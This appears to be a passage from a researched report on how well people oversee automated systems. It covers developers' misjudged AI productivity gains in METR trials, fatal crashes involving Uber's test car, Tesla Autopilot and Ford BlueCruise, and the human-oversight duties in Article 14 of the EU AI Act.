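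A correct belief about what AI cannot do can also become wrong within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its tasks, but leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

The same has happened to some of the misconceptions O'Brien and colleagues recorded. OpenAI let GPT-4 run Python code in 2023, at first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. A programmer who wrongly assumed in early 2023 that ChatGPT could run code would soon have been right. One who had learned that it couldn't might not have noticed the change, because people seldom ask for something they think is impossible.

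As models improve, someone whose opinion stays the same can go from overestimating AI to underestimating it. For example, a reviewer who thinks an AI is right 80% of the time overestimates it if the true figure is 63%, but underestimates it if a new version is right 97% of the time. The reviewer may then spend time on checks that are no longer worthwhile, or reject good work.

People who underestimate an AI at first can still overestimate it later. In a theoretical model by Dreyfuss and Raux, people who judge a steadily improving AI by human standards start using it too late, and once they start, they also use it for tasks that humans still do better.

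## Software developers who misjudged how much AI helped

In an experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. They made this mistake even though it should be easier to tell whether a tool saves time than to predict which questions a model will get wrong, since people who use a tool all day experience the result. The tools in the experiment are long out of date, so the slowdown does not describe current ones. The developers' misjudgment could still matter today, because better tools don't necessarily make people better at judging them.

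### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the experiment for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

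The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers thought an hour of work with AI replaced 75 minutes of work without it, when it replaced only about 50. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

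The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But they misjudged how AI would affect the time tasks took.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and did the work by hand.

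Sixteen people on mature projects can't represent all programmers. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated what repeat trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials. It put the probability of a slowdown at 66–79% and found that large speedups were also possible, even with the same AI.

### Why doing the work did not correct the belief

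A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without, and never learns how long it would have taken the other way. To judge how much AI helped, the developer can only compare different tasks, which vary a lot in length.

Suppose a typical task takes anywhere from half to twice the usual time, with or without AI. Each developer in the trial did roughly eight tasks with AI and seven without. With so few tasks, a developer could easily find by chance that the AI tasks took half as long or twice as long on average as the others. Reliably detecting a real saving of 20% would take about 300 tasks. At two hours each, that is nearly four months of full-time work, and the tool may have changed by then.

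With such weak evidence, the developers reasonably kept roughly their original belief, lowering their estimate of how much AI helped only from 24% to 20%. The slowdown was calculated from the times they had reported for every task. But like the physicians who saw every patient's outcome and still believed an AI's meaningless labels, they needed someone to add the figures up. The researchers also had to adjust for difficulty, because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment, the tasks done with AI took 34% longer.

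This explains why developers kept overestimating how much AI helped, but not why they overestimated it at the start. Some said work with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster, but the trial found no clear evidence on whether they were accepting slower work because it was easier. The misjudgment probably also wasted some of their time, since using AI was optional even when it was allowed, and developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped.

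Developers may also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which developers finished a small standard task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. That underestimate could be due to chance, because 35% falls within the confidence interval for the measured gain (21% to 89%).

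### When developers refuse to work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
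| 10 returning, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect, but METR thinks the estimates are unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

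Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, for an average of 35%. If the developer withholds half of the second group from the experiment, the measured saving will be only about 27%.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. The argument that the estimates are too low depends on developers having held back the tasks on which AI actually helps most. It therefore relies on their expectations, which were wrong on average in the first trial. But developers may be better at ranking tasks by how much AI helps than at estimating the total time saved. In that trial, they said AI was most useful for unfamiliar work, and the slowdown did seem smaller there.

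METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot that avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Both models are much newer than those in the first trial. The pilot measures how much a better model helps, but not how much AI helps compared with working without it.

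### What remains of the gap between belief and measurement

In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive chart that a project doesn't need.

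Working three times as fast saves 67% of the time, far more than the 18% measured for the returning developers. The difference doesn't show how much people exaggerate, because the survey covered different people using later tools, and the 18% is probably too low.

The survey shows some signs of exaggeration. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

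METR (2026) offers tentative evidence that developers can also underestimate how much AI helps. A language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of METR's technical staff and estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. Its estimates implied that AI made these tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. Several of the staff estimated their own speedups, and all of them gave lower figures than the model. But the staff may have been right, because the model tended to give longer times than people did when METR checked it against 34 human estimates. METR therefore treats the model's figures as a rough upper limit.

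As of May 2026, METR's own 2025 trial was the only field experiment it knew of that had compared how much people believed AI helped them with how much it measurably helped those same people. The trial shows that experienced developers can be wrong even about whether a tool helps. It can't show how wrong developers are about today's tools, or whether they still err in the same direction.

### Simple tasks and the speedup illusion

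*The efficiency-gain illusion*, from May 2026, tested beliefs about how much time AI saves on much simpler tasks. Its three experiments had 2,691 participants in total and used 24 tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. Each task took less than five minutes without help. The AI was a chatbot running on GPT-4o.

In the first experiment, people who could choose whether to use the chatbot used it for 47% of tasks. A separate group said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of tasks.

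The second experiment compared predicted times with actual ones. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them either with or without AI, assigned at random.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated their own speed fairly accurately but expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. Prompting alone took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people expected the whole task to take. On the easier version of each task, AI made people 10 seconds slower. The 7.5-second saving across all tasks could be due to chance. AI reduced the mental effort people reported, but by less than they had predicted.

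The third experiment tested whether experience helps. People first did two tasks with AI or two without it, then chose whether to use AI for two more easy ones. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The easy tasks were faster without AI, but people who had started with AI were less inclined to agree that they were. The researchers conclude that using AI made people's judgments of time worse.

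That conclusion is plausible, but the reported difference in beliefs is between people who had used AI and people who had worked alone, and some of it could arise because working alone taught people how quick the tasks were. The evidence that using AI encourages further use is stronger, because people who had worked alone later used AI about as often as a third group that had done no tasks.

The participants were also paid survey-takers using an older chatbot, and the researchers measured the effect only minutes later. Much of the delay came from typing or pasting a request into a chat window, a step that matters less when an agent works for an hour on its own. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people perceive time than of how much time current tools can save.

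### What a false sense of speed could mean for review

These errors all concern how much AI helps, whereas a reviewer needs to know where it fails. None of the studies tested whether people who overestimated the benefit also missed more mistakes, so any link to review is an inference.

People judge how much time AI saves and how often it gets things right from some of the same experience. In METR's first trial, some of the time developers spent using AI went to checking and repairing its work, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code. Someone who forgets how long those repairs took will overestimate the time saved and may also overestimate how often the AI gets things right. More generally, a person who can't tell from daily use whether a tool helps at all has weak feedback for judging its limits, which are harder to observe.

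The developers in the same trial, however, seem to have reviewed the AI's code carefully. Three quarters said they read every line, and they rejected most of its suggestions. A developer can evidently recognise bad code and still misjudge how long it took to deal with. Developers can find errors by looking at the code, but to judge how much time the AI saved, they have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

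The effect on the time set aside for review may be more direct. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied about 700 companies as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. After companies adopted coding agents, their developers submitted 23% more pull requests. If the same reviewers spent the same number of hours on them, each request would get 19% less time.

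But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review, which took longer after the companies started using agents. A manager who counts only the extra code will therefore overestimate the gain and may blame slow reviewers for limiting it. But reviewers also made more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision, so at least some of the delay probably came from people reading the code and finding things to fix.

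## Drivers supervising partly automated cars

Drivers who misjudge an automated car can kill someone and have only seconds to notice a mistake, whereas developers who misjudge an AI tool mostly lose time. In Level 2 automation, which many cars now have, the car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road. The driver remains responsible throughout but has nothing to approve, because the car carries on unless the driver steps in.

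### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental system that did all the driving on a mapped route while an employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to watch for trouble. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

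| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman, classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switched to "other", planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency, held back braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
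| 0.2 | Sounded an alert, planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turned the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in time, about 350 feet away. But the software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As the woman walked steadily across the road, the software therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object, often a motionless one. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

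Uber had added the one-second pause to keep the car from braking violently for false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the software would only slow the car gently. Uber relied on the operator to catch the emergencies that its software handled badly, but the software gave its only alert 0.2 seconds before impact rather than when the pause began.

### What the operator knew

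The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car travels a third of a mile in that time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking.

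Investigators found no sign of fatigue in the operator, who had been driving for about 45 minutes and had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before. They also ruled out ignorance of the system. Her three weeks of training had covered its limitations, she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and she told them she routinely encountered jaywalkers.

She could also respond quickly when the car alerted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was switching itself off, and she took control within three seconds. But she failed at her main task, which was to watch for problems without a prompt. She was watching television instead of keeping watch, so her lapse differed from an ordinary vigilance decrement, in which a person who is keeping watch gradually notices less.

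The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring of systems that seldom fail. That reading of the research is reasonable, but nobody measured how often she expected the car to fail, so she may have known the risk and been bored.

### How Uber set up the job

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to the driver, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

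If two people each looked away a third of the time, independently, both would be looking away only a ninth of the time. Uber's second operator would have provided less protection than that, because the job of recording events also required looking at a screen. But a colleague in the next seat would have noticed the driver watching a television show. The NTSB describes the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities as well as a second pair of eyes.

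A camera pointed at the driver could also have revealed the phone use, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. In late 2017, Uber gave her a performance award based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which shows whether a driver is watching the road.

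Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked.

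The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds.

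### Autopilot crashes that drivers could have seen coming

Uber paid and trained its operators to watch the road, whereas Tesla sells Autopilot, a Level 2 system, to ordinary drivers. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, 13 of which were fatal, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

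For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. That time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These figures don't measure how often drivers fail to catch Autopilot's mistakes, because they leave out drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash. They also can't be used to judge whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because Tesla received data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of crashes that police record. A crash in a car with Autopilot may also have another cause. In a fatal Texas crash, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden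 the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

But the review shows that many of these drivers had enough time to react. They had also met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so those requirements were a poor test of attention. Autopilot even discouraged drivers from taking part, because automatic steering switched off if they adjusted the steering themselves, while rival systems paused and then resumed. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier in combining weak checks on drivers with a system that drivers could use very freely.

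In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update. According to Teslarati, the update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering on roads other than motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

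That figure doesn't show whether drivers now watch the road. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024, after further crashes and its own preliminary tests of updated cars (Carrier Management, 2024).

### Do drivers think the car drives itself?

NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", saying it suggests that the driver is not in control. Rival manufacturers mostly use more modest words, such as "assist".

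The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, tested the effect of names in a 2019 survey of about 2,000 drivers. It told them the names of five systems but not what the systems could do. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with no more than 33% for any other name. A name can therefore mislead people who know nothing else about a system, but owners can also learn from the manual, the car's warnings and their own experience.

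In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% with Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. The names alone are unlikely to explain these differences, since "ProPILOT" sounds much like "Autopilot". Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, which may matter more than its name. Different cars also attract different buyers.

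Some of the drivers who were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving may have known that the cars needed supervision and felt safe ignoring the rule, rather than believing that the cars could drive themselves. It is also hard to prove that advertising caused a particular belief. In October 2026, a US appeals court decertified a class action over Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" claims because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*.

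### The Florida verdict

A driver's beliefs became central to a trial over a fatal crash near Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

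The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that McGee understood that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs and that he was responsible for driving safely. But he thought it would brake for a parked car. "I trusted the technology too much," he testified, according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025).

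A survey that asked McGee whether his car drove itself would probably have missed this mistake, because he understood the car in general but was wrong about what mattered at that junction. His testimony needs some caution, though, because he had reason to want the blame shared. Just after the crash, he told police that he had dropped his phone and looked down, and that he had been using "cruise control".

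Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says* reports that Tesla blamed the crash entirely on McGee because he was pressing the accelerator, and argued that no technology on the market in 2019 would have prevented it. Pressing the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. Just over a minute before impact, the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake.

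The victims' side argued that Tesla had misled customers about Autopilot and let them use it on unsuitable roads. According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was only for motorways and similar roads, but the car allowed it on this two-lane rural road. The car detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian but did not warn McGee about any of them.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the victims' side. Tesla owed $243 million, including about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

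The 33% is a judgment about responsibility and doesn't measure how much Autopilot raised the risk of a crash. The victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars without Autopilot.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

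### How drivers get around reminders

In three months, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Tesla's Autopilot became unavailable because he had ignored its warnings. They were often less than ten minutes apart. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last journey, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida records that Tesla had logged this misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of the feature.

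Drivers can also adapt to attention warnings without breaking any rule. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people new to Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month and set off 3,858 attention warnings over more than 12,000 miles. They typically responded within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel. Over the weeks, they learned how the warnings worked and let fewer escalate, but they did not become more attentive. Although the study was small, it shows how reminders can train people to do only what the sensor detects.

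Cameras that follow the driver's eyes are harder to fool than a steering wheel sensor, but they don't catch everything. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from 2024 in which Ford cars using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked, even though the vehicle ahead had just swerved out of the way.

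In the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver was looking at the car's central screen. Ford's camera system timed each glance away from the road, but a brief look up reset the timer. If an alert sounded after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and then up for half a second would never trigger it, despite watching the road only 11% of the time.

The driver in the second crash, in Philadelphia, had been drinking and was probably using her phone. Ford's system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

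The Tempe operator's glances also show how hard it is to choose a time limit. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, but only seven glances lasted three seconds or longer. During her final glance, an alarm with a three-second limit would have sounded about three seconds before impact. By the NTSB's estimate, braking had to begin about two seconds before impact, so she would have had roughly one second to look up, understand the danger and brake. An alarm would probably have helped more by discouraging her from using the phone earlier in the trip.

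### Separating attention, belief and design

| Crash | Where the driver's attention was | Evidence of a false belief | What the company's design allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Television show | None; training had covered the limits | One operator, recordings rarely checked, no early alert |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Dropped phone | Testimony that he expected the car to brake | Use on an unsuitable road, easy return after strikeouts |
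| San Antonio, 2024 | Central screen | Inferred from behaviour | Brief glances reset the timer |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Probably phone; also impaired by alcohol | Inferred from behaviour | Phone use in the line of sight, speeding |

The drivers in these cases turned to doing something else, or probably did, and none is known to have merely let their mind wander. A theory about tired or bored watchers therefore explains at most why they wanted to do something else.

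How much false beliefs contributed is less certain. The NTSB attributes both Ford crashes to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, but it infers the overreliance largely from the fact that the drivers weren't watching the road. A driver who knows the risk and picks up a phone anyway looks the same. As with reviewers of AI output, researchers could separate false beliefs from knowing risk-taking by showing a random half of drivers what their car fails to detect, then comparing how closely the two groups watch the road.

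The Key Largo crash is the best evidence that the two failures can combine. Reaching for a phone takes a few seconds, and the risk seems small to someone who expects the car to brake. McGee had also ignored enough warnings to get 23 strikeouts in three months, apparently without crashing, and that could easily have taught him that looking away was safe. But the operator in Tempe had been taught what the system could not do, so a correct belief about its abilities would not have been enough there.

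An attentive driver could probably have prevented the Tempe and Key Largo crashes or made them less severe, so it is fair to hold those drivers responsible. But the companies had evidence that drivers would not stay attentive. Uber had dismissed operators for using phones, and Tesla had a record of McGee's strikeouts. More training would have changed little in either case. A second operator or working emergency braking might have saved the woman in Tempe, and disabling Autopilot on the Key Largo road would at least have removed McGee's reason to rely on it.

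### The rules in 2026

The US still has no performance standard for systems that monitor drivers, and in March 2026 the NTSB said one was urgently needed. The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking. IIHS and the European New Car Assessment Programme run stricter tests, but manufacturers can sell cars that do badly in them. In its first ratings, in 2024, IIHS judged the safeguards on 11 of 14 partly automated systems poor. The EU has required distraction warnings in new car models since July 2024.

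A new US standard for automatic emergency braking covers situations like those in the two Ford crashes, which those cars probably couldn't handle. Better braking would protect people even when the driver isn't looking, but it could also give drivers another reason to look away. Regulators would struggle to measure either effect now. The NTSB found that manufacturers learn of some crashes late and report them inconsistently, and no federal rule requires cars to record what their partial automation was doing.

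## The EU's legal duty of oversight, and proposals to make it workable

The EU is making human oversight a legal duty for many risky uses of AI. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that build "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that sort job applications, assess credit or help the police. The oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

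### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to give their reviewers five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Each requirement is sensible, but people with much the same ability as the one it describes have still let errors through.

| The reviewer must be able to | A case where this was not enough |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice malfunctions | Uber had taught its operator in Tempe the test car's limits |
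| Stay aware of automation bias | Physicians trained in how AI fails still scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation reduced the harm from a biased AI only from about 11 percentage points to nine |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Anthropic's testers could reject any command but approved 86% of the dangerous ones |
| Stop the system | The Tempe operator could take control at any time but was watching television |

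Although most of these cases would fall outside Article 14, they show that the abilities are necessary but not sufficient, because a reviewer who can stop a system still has to notice a reason to do so.

Awareness of automation bias is the hardest of the five to build into a product. A company can display a warning, but *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

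The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Two people for a biometric match

The strictest rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out wanted people in a crowd. Under the text adopted in 2024, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply in some settings where a false match does the most harm.

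A second person helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 16%. But if half the false matches are obvious and the other half are close lookalikes, each person might catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the lookalikes. Each still catches 60% overall, but together they miss 25%. If the second person just trusts the first, they miss 40%, the same as one person alone.

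The word "separately" is therefore important. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), on human oversight, also distinguishes two people judging independently from one person reviewing another's decision. Independent judgments prevent the first opinion from influencing the second.

Checks by two people don't help if both share a false belief about the system. Green reports that police in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they were. Two officers who overestimate a system that much are likely to accept many of the same false matches.

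### Later deadlines and late standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

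The technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, according to lawmakers in the preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has meanwhile drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines matter for oversight because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems.

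The amendment also weakened a more general training duty. Organisations that build or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers wanted to spare smaller companies the cost. The change leaves employers with less of a duty to train people who check AI outside the high-risk categories.

### No required catch rate

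Article 14 doesn't set a required catch rate or require anyone to measure one, but Article 15 requires companies to state how accurate a high-risk system is. In the notation used earlier, buyers can expect to learn something about *e*, the AI's error rate, but not about *c* or *f*, which describe the reviewer.

A company could therefore provide all five abilities even if its customers' reviewers stopped only 15% of errors. A court might decide that such oversight isn't "effective", but it would need evidence of what share of errors the reviewers catch, and nobody has to collect that evidence.

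Lawmakers have good reasons not to set the same minimum catch rate for every system. A missed error does more harm in some uses than in others, and the catch rate depends on workloads that the company building the system doesn't control. Lawmakers could instead require organisations to measure and publish their catch rates.

Without such measurements, people tend to look at how often reviewers agree with the system. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment, then click one button to confirm it or another to change it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions of reoffending come true.

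The two figures suggest rubber-stamping but don't prove it. If the tool flags few prisoners, staff could reject many of its false alarms and still agree with most of its assessments.

Some regulators' guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Such guidance could make decisions worse. Suppose 20 of an AI's 1,000 outputs are wrong and an employer expects reviewers to reject 10%. A reviewer who catches all 20 errors would still have to reject 80 correct outputs to reach the target.

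### When the employer discourages objections

The EDPS paper, which doesn't interpret the law, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Article 14 mostly deals with the means to intervene and the information, while freedom and intentions depend much more on the employer.

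Poland's job centres, for example, used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, staff were supposed to check the notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued.

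Reviewers may also side with their employer without such orders. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a fair AI and others from a biased one. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The reviewers' goals were part of the problem, so a better interface would not have solved it.

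The EDPS recommends enough time for each review, regular outside audits and training that includes examples of the system failing. It cites research in which encountering failures during training reduced automation bias. Where there are too many decisions to check each one, people can review a sample afterwards, but a wrong decision may already have done harm by then. The paper also calls for standard ways to measure how well human oversight works, which would fill the main gap in Article 14.

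### Can a weak check make a bad system acceptable?

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green cites evidence suggesting that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. US judges, for example, often overrule an algorithm's advice to release a defendant, and tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green argues that requiring a check that doesn't work gives officials and the public a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have had to improve or reject.

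In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence. To improve sentences, the score has to change some of them, so the court must ask whether it is accurate enough.

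Responsibility can also shift to whoever is closest to the mistake. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor detective work. Yet the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

The first step of Green's argument is broader than the evidence supports. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Airport screeners can catch 88% of planted threats. Good human review can justify accepting an imperfect system, and the criticism applies most strongly where nobody knows how good the review is.

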